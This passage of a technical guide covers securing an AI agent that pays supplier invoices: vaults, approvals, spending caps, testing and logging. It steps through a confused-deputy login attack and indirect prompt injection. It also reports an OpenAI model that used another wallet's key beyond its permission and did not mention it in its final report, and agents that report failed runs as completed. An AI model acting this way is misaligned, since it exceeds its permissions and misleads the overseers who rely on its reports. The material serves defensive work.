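This is an example of the confused deputy, a program that uses its legitimate authority on behalf of someone who doesn't have that authority. The fraudster has no access to the company's bank account, but the agent does. On a risk scale with a maximum of 25, Kenney and colleagues estimate that a vault reduces the risk from a secret pasted into a prompt from 25 to 4, but reduces the risk from indirect prompt injection only from 25 to 12, and the risk from a connector with too many permissions only from 20 to 15. These are estimates rather than measurements, but the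 ordering is plausible because a vault doesn't judge whether a payment is right. The company still needs the checks on the recipient and its source, along with approvals and spending limits.

#### A confused deputy in the login process

The invoice service itself can become a confused deputy when it connects many client programs to the bank under one fixed identity. *Security Best Practices* describes the attack, which would go like this:

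1. The bookkeeper allows the invoice service to use the company's bank account. The bank's login page stores a cookie in the bookkeeper's browser as a record of this consent.
2. An attacker registers their own program with the invoice service and gives a web address they control.
3. The attacker sends the bookkeeper a link that starts a login for the attacker's program.
4. The bookkeeper clicks it. The bank's login page sees the invoice service's usual identity and the cookie, so it skips the consent screen.
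5. The invoice service sends an authorization code to the attacker's address. The attacker exchanges the code for a token and can now act through the service as the bookkeeper.

The bank's token never leaves the invoice service, so storing it in a vault wouldn't help. The service has to ask for the bookkeeper's consent separately for each program before sending the bookkeeper to the bank. Its consent page should show the program's name, the access the program requests and the address that will receive the code.

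#### The OpenAI agent that spent someone else's test currency

An agent may also find a credential that nobody gave it. On 15 October 2026, OpenAI reported an incident from 26 June, when it was training an internal model in its GPT-5.6 Sol family. According to The Block's *OpenAI says research model spent another wallet's testnet ETH without authorization* (2026), OpenAI had asked the model to update a prototype for trading cryptocurrency. The task included putting programs on Sepolia, a test version of the Ethereum network whose currency has no market value.

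Sepolia still charges fees in that currency. According to OpenAI's report, quoted in Engadget's *An OpenAI research agent 'stole' test Ethereum to finish a coding task*, the company "supplied no funded wallet" and gave the model no permission to spend from an account it found. The model first tried and failed to get free test currency. It then wrote a script that generated wallets and their private keys from recovery phrases (also called seed phrases) that developers commonly use. The script checked 362 addresses and found one with enough money, and the model used that wallet's key to pay the fees.

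Protos' *OpenAI agent questions its own ethics after going rogue to steal crypto* reports that the model's recorded reasoning included the question of whether this was ethical and the conclusion that the funds were "effectively abandoned" and had no value. Its final message to the user didn't mention the wallet. OpenAI discovered the incident three months later, on 25 September, after expanding its monitoring.

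This incident shows a different limit of vaults, which protect the secrets stored in them but don't prevent an agent from using a secret it finds or computes elsewhere. The missing wallet was supposed to limit what the model could do, but the model found a way around that. This wasn't a confused deputy, because no attacker misled the model and OpenAI hadn't given it access to the wallet.

A network rule would have been more effective. If the agent's requests can leave only through the vault, and only to approved hosts, the agent can't send a transaction signed with someone else's key. OpenAI responded similarly, adding safeguards against live internet access in such tasks and monitoring that alerts security staff if a model gets it anyway. The case also shows why a company shouldn't rely on the agent's own report of which credentials it used.

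### What to do after a credential leaks

If the bookkeeper has pasted the bank's token into a chat, the company should treat the token as stolen, even without signs of misuse. A thief's requests would look legitimate to the bank, and waiting for evidence would give the thief more time to use the token.

1. **Revoke the token.** The company asks the bank to stop accepting it, along with any refresh token that could replace it. Payments will stop for a while, but a late payment to Halden is easier to fix than a theft.
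2. **Replace it.** An administrator gets a new token with the narrowest suitable scope and enters it directly into the vault. Nobody should send it by chat or email on the way.
3. **Search for copies.** The search should cover conversation histories, logs, agent memory, generated files and error reports. Once the bank has revoked the token, staff can search for the full string without worrying that the search tool will log it.
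4. **Check how it was used.** The company asks the bank for every request made with the token since it first appeared in the chat, and compares the list with the harness's own record. Any request that the harness didn't make needs investigation, including requests that only read data.
5. **Close the route.** The harness can block text that looks like a credential before it reaches the model, and offer a link to the vault's settings page instead. Logging software should remove authorization headers, cookies and signed links, while keeping the connector's name and a request number so that staff can still trace what happened.

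The company has to revoke exposed credentials before it starts deleting copies of them, because it may never find every copy. Chen and colleagues report that when developers deleted credentials from their published skills, the same credentials remained in more than 50 independent copies of the repositories. Those copies are harmless only if the issuing service no longer accepts the credentials.

An ordinary cryptocurrency wallet has no bank or other issuer that can revoke its private key or recovery phrase. If either leaks, the owner has to create a new wallet on a clean device and move the funds before the thief does. The owner should then tell everyone who pays into the old address to stop using it, since the thief can take anything that arrives there later.

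## Approvals and limits on damage

A credential vault adds the bank's token to every payment the harness lets through, even if the money is going to a fraudster. If earlier checks miss something, a person may still refuse the payment, and preset limits can keep the loss small.

### When to ask a person

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the typical rule that an agent should ask for approval if it is unlikely to succeed, if the action is irreversible, or if the cost is above the amount it may spend alone. Taken literally, the rule covers nearly every bank transfer, because the sender usually can't undo one. An agent that pays 400 invoices a month would send the company's bookkeeper 400 requests, almost all of them harmless. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* warns that reviewing every action leads to rubber-stamping, and advises pausing only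 where a person's judgement changes the outcome.

A person adds little to a routine Halden payment, since code has already compared the account with the supplier's record and the amount with the order. The harness should ask when code can't settle the matter:

- The recipient is new, or its account has changed.
- The amount is above the order or above the limit for unattended payments.
- Recent payments together exceed a set total.
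- Two checks disagree, for instance because the bank reports only a close match for the name.

*Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) presents ASU, an approval system for agents that uses similar triggers. The running total is there to stop an agent from splitting a large payment into several that each stay below the limit.

### What the screen must show

Suppose the fraudster's altered invoice reaches a pipeline that refers unfamiliar accounts to the bookkeeper. A poor confirmation might look like this:

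> Halden Paper's invoice is ready to pay as usual. Send 18,400 złoty to 51 99…20 81? **Approve** / **Cancel**

The model wrote this after reading the fraudster's invoice. It took the name from the invoice, shortened the account number and added a false "as usual". In a good confirmation, the harness fills in every field from the payment it is about to send and from the company's own records:

| Field | What the bookkeeper sees |
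|---|---|
| Account to be paid | 51 9999 0000 0077 1200 4635 2081 |
| Owner in the supplier database | **None. No supplier has this account.** |
| Supplier named on the invoice | Halden Paper, whose account on record is 97 9999 0000 0012 3456 7890 4417 |
| New recipient | **Yes. The company has never paid this account.** |
| Amount | 18,400.00 złoty, which matches the order |
| Source of the account number | Invoice attached to an email |
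| Available actions | Reject, or phone Halden on the number in its record |

The owner's name must come from the supplier's record, or from the bank's payee-name check where one exists. The bookkeeper can read the full account number to Halden over the phone, but the harness does the comparison and displays the result. The approve button appears only after somebody has recorded the phone call.

It is best to leave the agent's explanation off the approval screen. Kodathala and colleagues simulated an approver who believes whatever the agent writes. Attacks succeeded 54% of the time when the screen showed the explanation, even with the correct details next to it, and 5% of the time when it did not.

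### Why people approve wrong payments

A reviewer who sees only the agent's summary may find nothing wrong with a harmful request. Kodathala and colleagues tested this with 15 language models as approvers and 23 examples of attacks. The models refused 30% of the attacks when they saw the agent's description, and 98% when they saw a card built from the actual call. With the card, they also refused 16% of harmless requests, mostly because the test messages contained placeholder text. The study had no human participants, so it doesn't show how much the card would help a human reviewer.

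The results also don't mean that a model should approve payments. The models did worst, at 88%, when the attacker had openly replaced one value with another. Some accepted the new value if it was plausible, as a fraudster's account number would be.

People are also more likely to accept a value that is already filled in. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes two known causes. Automation bias can lead people to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong, and anchoring makes them more likely to agree with the system's decision if they see it first. The same weakness helped the Princeton researchers' false memories work, because the agent offered the attacker's address as the default. So for a new supplier, the bookkeeper should type in the number heard on the phone before seeing the one on the invoice, and code should compare the two.

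Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest recent test of habitual approval. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding job and, partway through, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

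Anthropic published these figures to support replacing the requests with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers worked in an artificial environment where they had little to lose, and a bookkeeper handling the company's money may take more care. The testers who got through 50 requests may also have been the quickest to click, so fatigue may not explain the whole drop. Even so, human approval that misses six out of seven dangerous commands is a weak final safeguard, but Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

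In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests but reject 39% of the plans it proposes. This may mean they think harder about larger, rarer decisions. But a user can reject a plan because they wanted something else, so the 39% doesn't measure how well people spot danger.

In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people who use AI tools said they skimmed summaries and approved commands without examining them, though they took more care when they thought the stakes were high. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the approval request didn't make clear what the command would do. Some reports had both problems. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues from modelling, without a human study,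 that a reviewer who gets five requests a day may stop more attacks than one who gets 500.

### Tying an approval to one payment

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes the usual approval sequence, in which the agent pauses, a person sees structured information, and the agent resumes only after an explicit, recorded decision. The payment the agent then makes must also be the one the person saw. European rules already require this when people make payments themselves. Kodathala and colleagues explain that the code a payer enters for a remote payment is valid only for the amount and payee shown on the screen.

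The defence that Weng (2026), in *What You Approve Is What Executes*, proposes for agents is a mediator, a separate program between the agent and everything it can affect. The mediator builds the approval screen from the real action, links the approval to that action's hash, and refuses to run anything else under it. In the Halden pipeline, the harness can do this in four steps:

1. It stores the frozen payment, including the full account number, amount, currency, reference and invoice number, and computes its hash.
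2. It builds the approval screen from the stored object. It records the decision with the hash, the approver's name and an expiry time.
3. Before paying, it computes the hash again. It continues only if the hash matches and the approval is unused and still in date.
4. It marks the approval as used and sends the stored payment. It doesn't ask the model to write the call again.

If the amount changes from 18,400 to 18,401 złoty, the hash no longer matches and the bookkeeper has to approve the new payment. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) also resumes from a stored copy of the call, so the arguments can't change while the agent waits for an answer.

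Facts outside the payment can change too. Teaching slides from UT Austin include preconditions in the object that a person approves. For Halden, the preconditions would be that the invoice is still unpaid and the supplier's record still lists the same account. The harness should check both again just before it pays.

Weng's prototype refused all three altered actions in its test, which shows that the code works but is little evidence of how it would perform against determined attackers. The defence depends on every action passing through the mediator and on the agent being unable to touch the approval screen, but the prototype enforces neither. Weng designed it for shell commands, which are hard to interpret, and it couldn't explain 87% of 28,798 ordinary ones. A payment should be much easier to explain, because it has only a few fields and the harness can display them all.

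Developers can't assume that an agent framework ties each approval to the arguments of the tool call. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that some systems, including ChatGPT Actions, ask for approval by tool instead of by literal command. Kodathala and colleagues tested eight approval mechanisms in popular frameworks and found that four allowed the action to change after a person had approved it. None of the seven they tested for flooding limited how many approval requests an agent could make in one run.

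An "allow similar payments" option needs the same precision. In ASU, such a permission fixes the recipient, caps the amount and the number of uses, and expires. Even with these limits, when Kodathala and colleagues simulated an approver who sometimes approves without reading, offering these permissions raised the success rate of one type of attack from 30% to 70%, because a single careless approval also covered later payments.

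*I-HITL* (Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues, 2026), a study from Cornell Tech and Yale, concludes that the approval has to travel over a channel that ends at something the agent can't access or imitate, whatever the screen looks like.

### Limits that work when the checks fail

Limits don't depend on anyone recognising that a payment is wrong. They differ in what they contain and how they fail:

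| Limit | What it does | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Cap per payment | Stops one very large payment | The money leaves in many smaller payments |
| Cap per day | Bounds the total for that day | Nobody notices for several days |
| Delay for new recipients | Gives people time to cancel the first payment | Nobody looks, or the money goes to an existing supplier by mistake |
| Reversible payment method | Lets the company recover the money | The recipient moves the money first |
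| Small test transfer | Shows whether a small sum reaches the supplier | The main payment goes to a different account |

#### The largest loss under a daily cap

Suppose the agent is allowed to spend 50,000 złoty a day. It starts making wrong payments at 16:00 on Friday, and the bookkeeper notices and stops it at 09:00 on Monday, 65 hours later.

If the cap resets at midnight, the agent can spend the full amount on each of four calendar days. A cap that applies to any 24-hour period is stricter. Under that cap, the largest loss is *D* × ⌈*T*/24⌉, where *D* is the cap, *T* is the number of hours until someone stops the agent, and the brackets mean rounding up. Here *T* is 65, so the largest loss is 3*D*.

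| Rule | Largest possible loss |
|---|---|
| 50,000 złoty a day, resetting at midnight | 4 × 50,000 = 200,000 złoty |
| 50,000 złoty in any 24 hours | 3 × 50,000 = 150,000 złoty |
| The same, with no payments at weekends | 2 × 50,000 = 100,000 złoty |
| The same, with at most 5,000 złoty in any 24 hours to new recipients | 2 × 5,000 = 10,000 złoty, if all the money goes to new recipients |

The fraudulent Halden payment of 18,400 złoty is well below the general cap, so only the lower cap for new recipients would stop it. The company should treat an account as new for some weeks after its first payment. Otherwise, the fraudster could receive a small sum and then qualify for the higher cap.

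The harness has to count payments that are still in progress, because otherwise two simultaneous payments could each pass the check and together exceed the cap. It must also keep the running total itself. Kodathala and colleagues found that in the reference code of the Agent Payments Protocol, a standard for purchases by agents, a budget limits total spending only if the developer's software stores and adds up earlier payments. If it doesn't, two payments that are each within the budget both go through, even if their sum exceeds it.

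A thief with the bank's token can bypass a spending cap in the harness, so the bank or wallet provider should enforce one as well. For example, Circle's wallets for agents have caps per transaction, day, week and month, according to Breckenridge and colleagues. The agent shouldn't be able to raise any of these caps.

#### The Lobstar Wilde transfer

Lobstar Wilde was an agent with its own cryptocurrency wallet and an account on X. It intended to send a stranger tokens worth about $300 but sent every token of that type in its wallet. SolanaFloor valued the tokens sent at about $441,000.

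The agent's operator, pashpashpash, explains the cause in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*. Days earlier, the token's creator had given the agent about 52 million tokens, 5% of the supply. The agent's only record of this was in its conversation. A malformed message then made the conversation unusable, and the operator started a new session. The agent read its old transcripts and went back to buying tokens and giving them away, but it didn't recall that it already owned a large number. It bought about $300 worth, checked the balance afterwards, mistook all 52 million for the new purchase and sent them.

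ChainCatcher reports another explanation from a user on X, who suggested that a decimal point was misplaced. The user thought the intended amount was 52,439 tokens, about a thousandth of the 52,439,283 that the agent sent. The operator's account is one person's analysis of his own system, but it is more convincing because he had access to the agent's files and it explains why the transfer emptied the wallet.

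With a limit of $500 per transfer, the harness would have refused the payment in either case, whatever had made the amount wrong. The limit must apply to the transfer's value, because a limit on the number of tokens becomes too loose when their price rises. The harness could also have taken the amount from the purchase receipt, which lists only the new tokens, instead of from the wallet's balance.

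#### A test transfer that failed

In December 2025, a cryptocurrency trader moving 50 million USDT first sent a test payment, at 3:06 UTC according to CoinGape's *Nearly $50M in USDT Stolen After Address Poisoning Scam*. ForkLog's *Investor Loses Nearly $50 Million in Address Poisoning Attack* reports that these 50 USDT went to the correct wallet. The attack began after the test, according to the security firm Scam Sniffer, cited in BeInCrypto's *Crypto Trader Suffers $50 million Loss Following Address Poisoning Attack* (2025). A payment of 0.005 USDT put a lookalike address into the trader's transaction history. At 3:32, the trader copied that address and sent it the remaining 49,999,950 USDT.

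In the $70 million loss of May 2024, the main payment went to a different address from the test payment. The harness can prevent this by locking in the address before the test payment and using it for both payments. It should send the main payment only after the recipient has confirmed, through contact details already on file, that the test payment arrived. The blockchain's confirmation isn't enough, because it would also confirm a payment to a thief's wallet.

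A one-day hold on transfers to new recipients would also have helped. The lookalike address had never received a payment from the trader, so the hold would have left time to compare the addresses before the transfer went through.

Tether, which issues USDT, can freeze stolen funds, but CoinGape reports that the thief exchanged them within 30 minutes for DAI, a currency without that central control. The trader would have had to notice the error and reach Tether within that time for a freeze to help. A company that pays its suppliers in USDT or a similar currency should put the delay before the payment, while it still controls the money.

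## Testing the pipeline and investigating a wrong transfer

Caps and delays limit the loss from a wrong payment, but the company also needs to know how often the pipeline would make one. An acceptance test can estimate this before any real money moves. The developer connects the Halden pipeline to a fake bank that accepts every payment and records the receiving account. The agent then processes test invoices whose correct accounts the developer already knows.

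### Cases that invite a mix-up

Ordinary tests can miss wrong-account errors because, as tianpan.co points out, the made-up identifiers in them are all distinct. The Halden test needs identifiers that are easy to confuse:

| Case | Example |
|---|---|
| Same beginning | 97 9999 0000 0012 3456 7890 4417 and 97 9999 0000 0012 3456 7890 4514 |
| Same ending | 97 9999 0000 0012 3456 7890 4417 and 06 8888 0000 0012 3456 7890 4417 |
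| One character different | Supplier IDs S-20417 and S-20418 |
| Far back in the context | The agent reads Halden's record, then 50 other invoices, then pays Halden |
| Several similar records in one result | A search returns Halden Paper's current and closed accounts and Halden Packaging's account |
| More than one tool | The agent looks up the account, saves it in a draft in the accounting system, reads the draft back and pays |

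The one-character case uses supplier IDs because the checksum in Polish account numbers prevents two valid numbers from differing in only one digit. The 50-invoice case is included because models tend to perform worse as their input grows. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) found this even on simple tasks in 18 models, all of which are now old.

With handles, the model never sees the account numbers, so the similar numbers test whether the harness gives each number its own handle and translates the handle back correctly. The model still has to choose the right handle, and similar names and dates test that choice. In *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents*, agents made no mistakes with near-duplicate records or similar customer accounts. But when the right calendar event depended on its date, agents that had to act without asking chose the wrong event in at least 90% of runs. The study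 had only 60 tasks, so each category was small, but the Halden test should still include a supplier whose account changes on a certain date.

### Adding a false value

Each clean test case needs a matching case in which one source holds a false account number, as in FactAuthBench. The false number could be in the email, a notes field, the payment history or the account field. If it is in one of the first three, the agent should pay the correct account or stop. If it is in the account field, the harness should stop the payment because the number differs from the one in the company's ledger.

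The two versions should otherwise be identical, or the developer won't know what caused a different result. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (2026) keeps the task, the statement and its position the same and changes only the authority of the statement's source. *When Memory Becomes Authority* (2026) uses pairs in which the same tool action is required in one version and prohibited in the other. For Halden, the account ending in 2081 could appear only in an email in one version, so the agent must not pay it. In the other, staff have confirmed the account by phone and entered it in Halden's record, so the agent must pay it, and a pipeline that refuses every unfamiliar account fails.

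A defence that treats strong influence from a tool as a sign of attack could block ordinary lookups. *Influence Is Not Authority* (2026) examined 29 legitimate decisions by agents. Evidence from the user was the main influence in 75.0% of cases where the user had supplied the necessary value, but in 16.7% of cases where the agent had to look it up.

The developer should also test the harness without the model. If the model resists every false email, the checks behind it never have to block a harmful call, so the developer can't tell whether they work. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) avoids this problem by constructing the harmful tool calls directly. The Halden test can do the same by sending the harness a payment call with a changed recipient.

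### The intended-identifier rate

The main measure is the intended-identifier rate, the share of the payments made that went to the intended account. tianpan.co proposes it under the name "identifier-fidelity rate". Task success is different because it counts every case, including those in which the agent stopped without paying. Suppose two versions of the pipeline each process 1,000 clean invoices:

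| Result | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Paid the intended account | 938 | 990 |
| Paid another account | 2 | 10 |
| Refused or blocked a valid payment | 60 | 0 |
| Task success | 93.8% | 99.0% |
| Intended-identifier rate | 938 of 940, or 99.8% | 990 of 1,000, or 99.0% |

Version B has the higher task success but makes five times as many wrong payments.

The intended-identifier rate can mislead too, because an agent that makes one correct payment and refuses the rest scores 100%. The developer should therefore also report refusals by the agent and valid payments blocked by the harness. In *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents*, a rule that let agents act only when one record was a clear match reduced wrong-target actions from 26.0% of runs to zero, but it also reduced task success from 74.0% to 31.7%. The study reports no unnecessary questions, but it counts them only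 in tasks with a single plausible record. Its other figures imply that agents with this rule did not act in 60% of all runs even though the task had one correct answer.

Testers need to report the cases with false values separately, counting how often the agent paid the false account, paid the right one, or stopped. These counts must come from the fake bank's records because agents may report failed runs as completed. In tests by Yang and colleagues, they did so in 665 of 949 failed runs.

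It also helps to record how often the model chose the wrong account before any check ran, because the exact-match check could otherwise hide that the model is getting worse.

### How many trials are enough

A test with no errors doesn't prove that the error rate is zero. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, give the exact calculation. If the true error rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

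(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For large *n*, this is very close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. At 400 invoices a month, the company makes 4,800 payments a year, which gives these limits:

| Independent trials without an error | Upper bound on the error rate | Wrong payments a year at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 48 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | About 5 |
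| 30,000 | 0.01% | About 1 every two years |

The true rate may be much lower than the bound. A single error in 3,000 trials raises the bound to about 0.16%. The bound also applies only to the mixture of cases in the test. If the 3,000 trials are divided equally among ten kinds of case, each kind has 300 trials and a bound of 1%.

#### Repeated runs

Running 300 invoices ten times each gives 3,000 runs, but not 3,000 independent trials. A model that copies a number correctly once will probably do so again. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives the standard correction, in which *m* is the number of runs per case and *ρ* measures how similar those runs are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical:

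effective sample size = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

If *ρ* is 0.5, the 3,000 runs are equivalent to about 545 independent trials, and the upper bound is 0.55% instead of 0.1%. *ρ* can be higher. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found values from 0.50 to 0.93 when models judged the same item ten times, so ten judgements were equivalent to only one or two independent ones. Copying errors may cluster differently, and a test with no errors can't show how strongly. The cautious choice is to count each distinct invoice once, which gives 300 trials and a bound of 1%.

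Repeating a test adds almost no information if the developer sets the model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its output, to zero. *GYROval* (2026), a test of models' cultural values, found hardly any variation between such runs. Counting each run separately would have inflated its sample from 225 to 6,750. Invoices that a program generates from a few templates also repeat one another, though to a lesser degree.

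#### A changed model or an adapting attacker

The bound applies only to the pipeline as tested. A new model, a rewritten prompt or another tool could change the error rate, so the developer should pin the model version where the provider allows it and repeat the test after each change.

An attacker weakens the claim further by searching for cases that fail. In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reports tests on a Claude model from October 2024. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, compared with 81% for the strongest attack designed for that model. Repeated attempts also raised the average success rate on a set of five harmful tasks, from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25.

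Newer models are still vulnerable to attack. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that in more than 250,000 attempts against 13 leading models, at least one attack succeeded against each. So 3,000 trials without a failure can support a claim that the rate of copying errors is below 0.1%, but not a claim that fewer than 0.1% of attacks will succeed.

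### What to log

To explain a wrong payment, an investigator has to find the first step at which the account number was wrong. The harness should record the number at each step instead of only the final result:

| Log entry | What to record |
|---|---|
| Source record | The record's ID, field, version and value, and when the harness read it |
| Value the model wrote | The exact text of the argument, before any code changes it |
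| Value checked | The account number in the frozen payment |
| Value executed | The account number in the request to the bank |
| Policy decision | Which rules ran, their results, and who approved the payment, if anyone did |

The log should also list the handles and descriptions the model could choose from. *ToolFence* (2026) labels each argument as coming from the user, a named tool or the model. For Halden, the label should also name the field, since the account field and the notes field come from the same tool.

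A record of only the agent's calls and their results isn't enough, because it tends to make the model look responsible for changes that happened after it wrote the call. Yang and colleagues instead compared what the agent sent with what the next program received. In a sample of 102 failed commands, this comparison correctly identified 54 of the 56 failures caused between the agent and the next program.

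#### Keyed hashes and secrets

The payment log can store full supplier account numbers if few people have access to it. Logs that go to more people, or to an outside monitoring company, should store a keyed hash instead. The hash is a fingerprint computed from the number and a secret key, so the same number always produces the same fingerprint.

An ordinary hash gives an account number little protection. Someone who knows a Polish account's bank and branch has only 16 digits left to guess, and trying them all at 10 billion guesses a second takes about 12 days. With a keyed hash, an outsider can't test guesses without the key. The harness should remove spaces from the account number before hashing it and keep the key away from the logs.

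A keyed hash shows whether two numbers match, but not how they differ. Once hashed, a number with one wrong digit and a fraudster's number look equally unrelated to Halden's, so an investigator needs the full numbers to tell a copying error from a substitution.

The bank's API token must never appear in a log, because anyone who can read the log could use the token. The acceptance test can check this by putting a canary credential in the vault and searching every log for it afterwards.

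### Diagnosing a wrong payment

Suppose the company put the pipeline into use before adding the rule that sends changed accounts to a person. On Tuesday, Halden phones to say that it hasn't received its 18,400 złoty. The bookkeeper finds this in the log:

| Log entry | Recorded value |
|---|---|
| Source record | Halden's account field, version 8: 51 9999 0000 0077 1200 4635 2081 |
| Value the model wrote | A2, described as "Halden Paper, current account" |
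| Value checked | 51 9999 0000 0077 1200 4635 2081 |
| Value executed | 51 9999 0000 0077 1200 4635 2081 |
| Policy decision | Allowed, because the account matches the supplier's record |

The bookkeeper can rule out three of the four possible failures:

1. **Stolen token.** The bank's statement shows one payment, with the same time and reference as the harness's entry. A thief's payment would appear on the statement but not in the log.
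2. **Altered on the way.** The checked number, the executed number and the number on the bank's statement are the same. The harness logs only the call it receives, so a router could still have changed the handle before then. This company connects directly to the model provider. With a router, the bookkeeper would need a copy of the response from the provider.
3. **Miscopied by the model.** The model wrote A2, which was the right choice from the descriptions it had. If it had written A3, it would have confused the two companies. In a pipeline without handles, a number that matches nothing in the context would suggest a copying error.

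The remaining explanation is that the number in the source was false. Version 7 of Halden's record lists an account ending in 4417. The record's history shows that the agent changed the account number on Thursday after reading an email about a new bank. The agent could do this because the developer had forgotten to remove its permission to edit supplier records.

### First steps of recovery

The company should stop the agent before anyone tries to repair the damage. An agent that learns Halden is still unpaid might send another 18,400 złoty to the fraudster. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, studied agents whose code failed after making some of its changes. They estimate that the agents' attempts to recover did lasting harm in 24.6% of these cases. A search for repeated calls found only 41% of the harm, so blocking duplicate payments isn't enough.

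With the agent stopped, the bookkeeper should:

1. Phone the bank, report the fraud and ask it to recall the transfer. This comes first because the fraudster may move the money at any time.
2. Save the logs, the email and every version of Halden's record before anyone corrects them.
3. Search for other payments to the same account and other supplier records that the agent has edited, and hold any payments to those suppliers.
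4. Phone Halden on a number from before Thursday, since the fraudster may have changed the contact details too. Then restore the correct account.
5. Pay Halden by hand, with a second person checking the account.

If the cause had been a stolen token, the company would also have to revoke and replace it immediately.

The developer then removes the agent's permission to edit supplier records and adds the incident to the acceptance test. In the new case, an email announces a new account for Halden the day before an invoice arrives. The agent passes if the record still has the account ending in 4417 and no money goes to the account ending in 2081. To pass the paired clean case, the agent must pay a new account that staff have confirmed by phone. The agent should pass both cases before it makes another real payment, and tianpan.co advises replaying such cases on every model upgrade.
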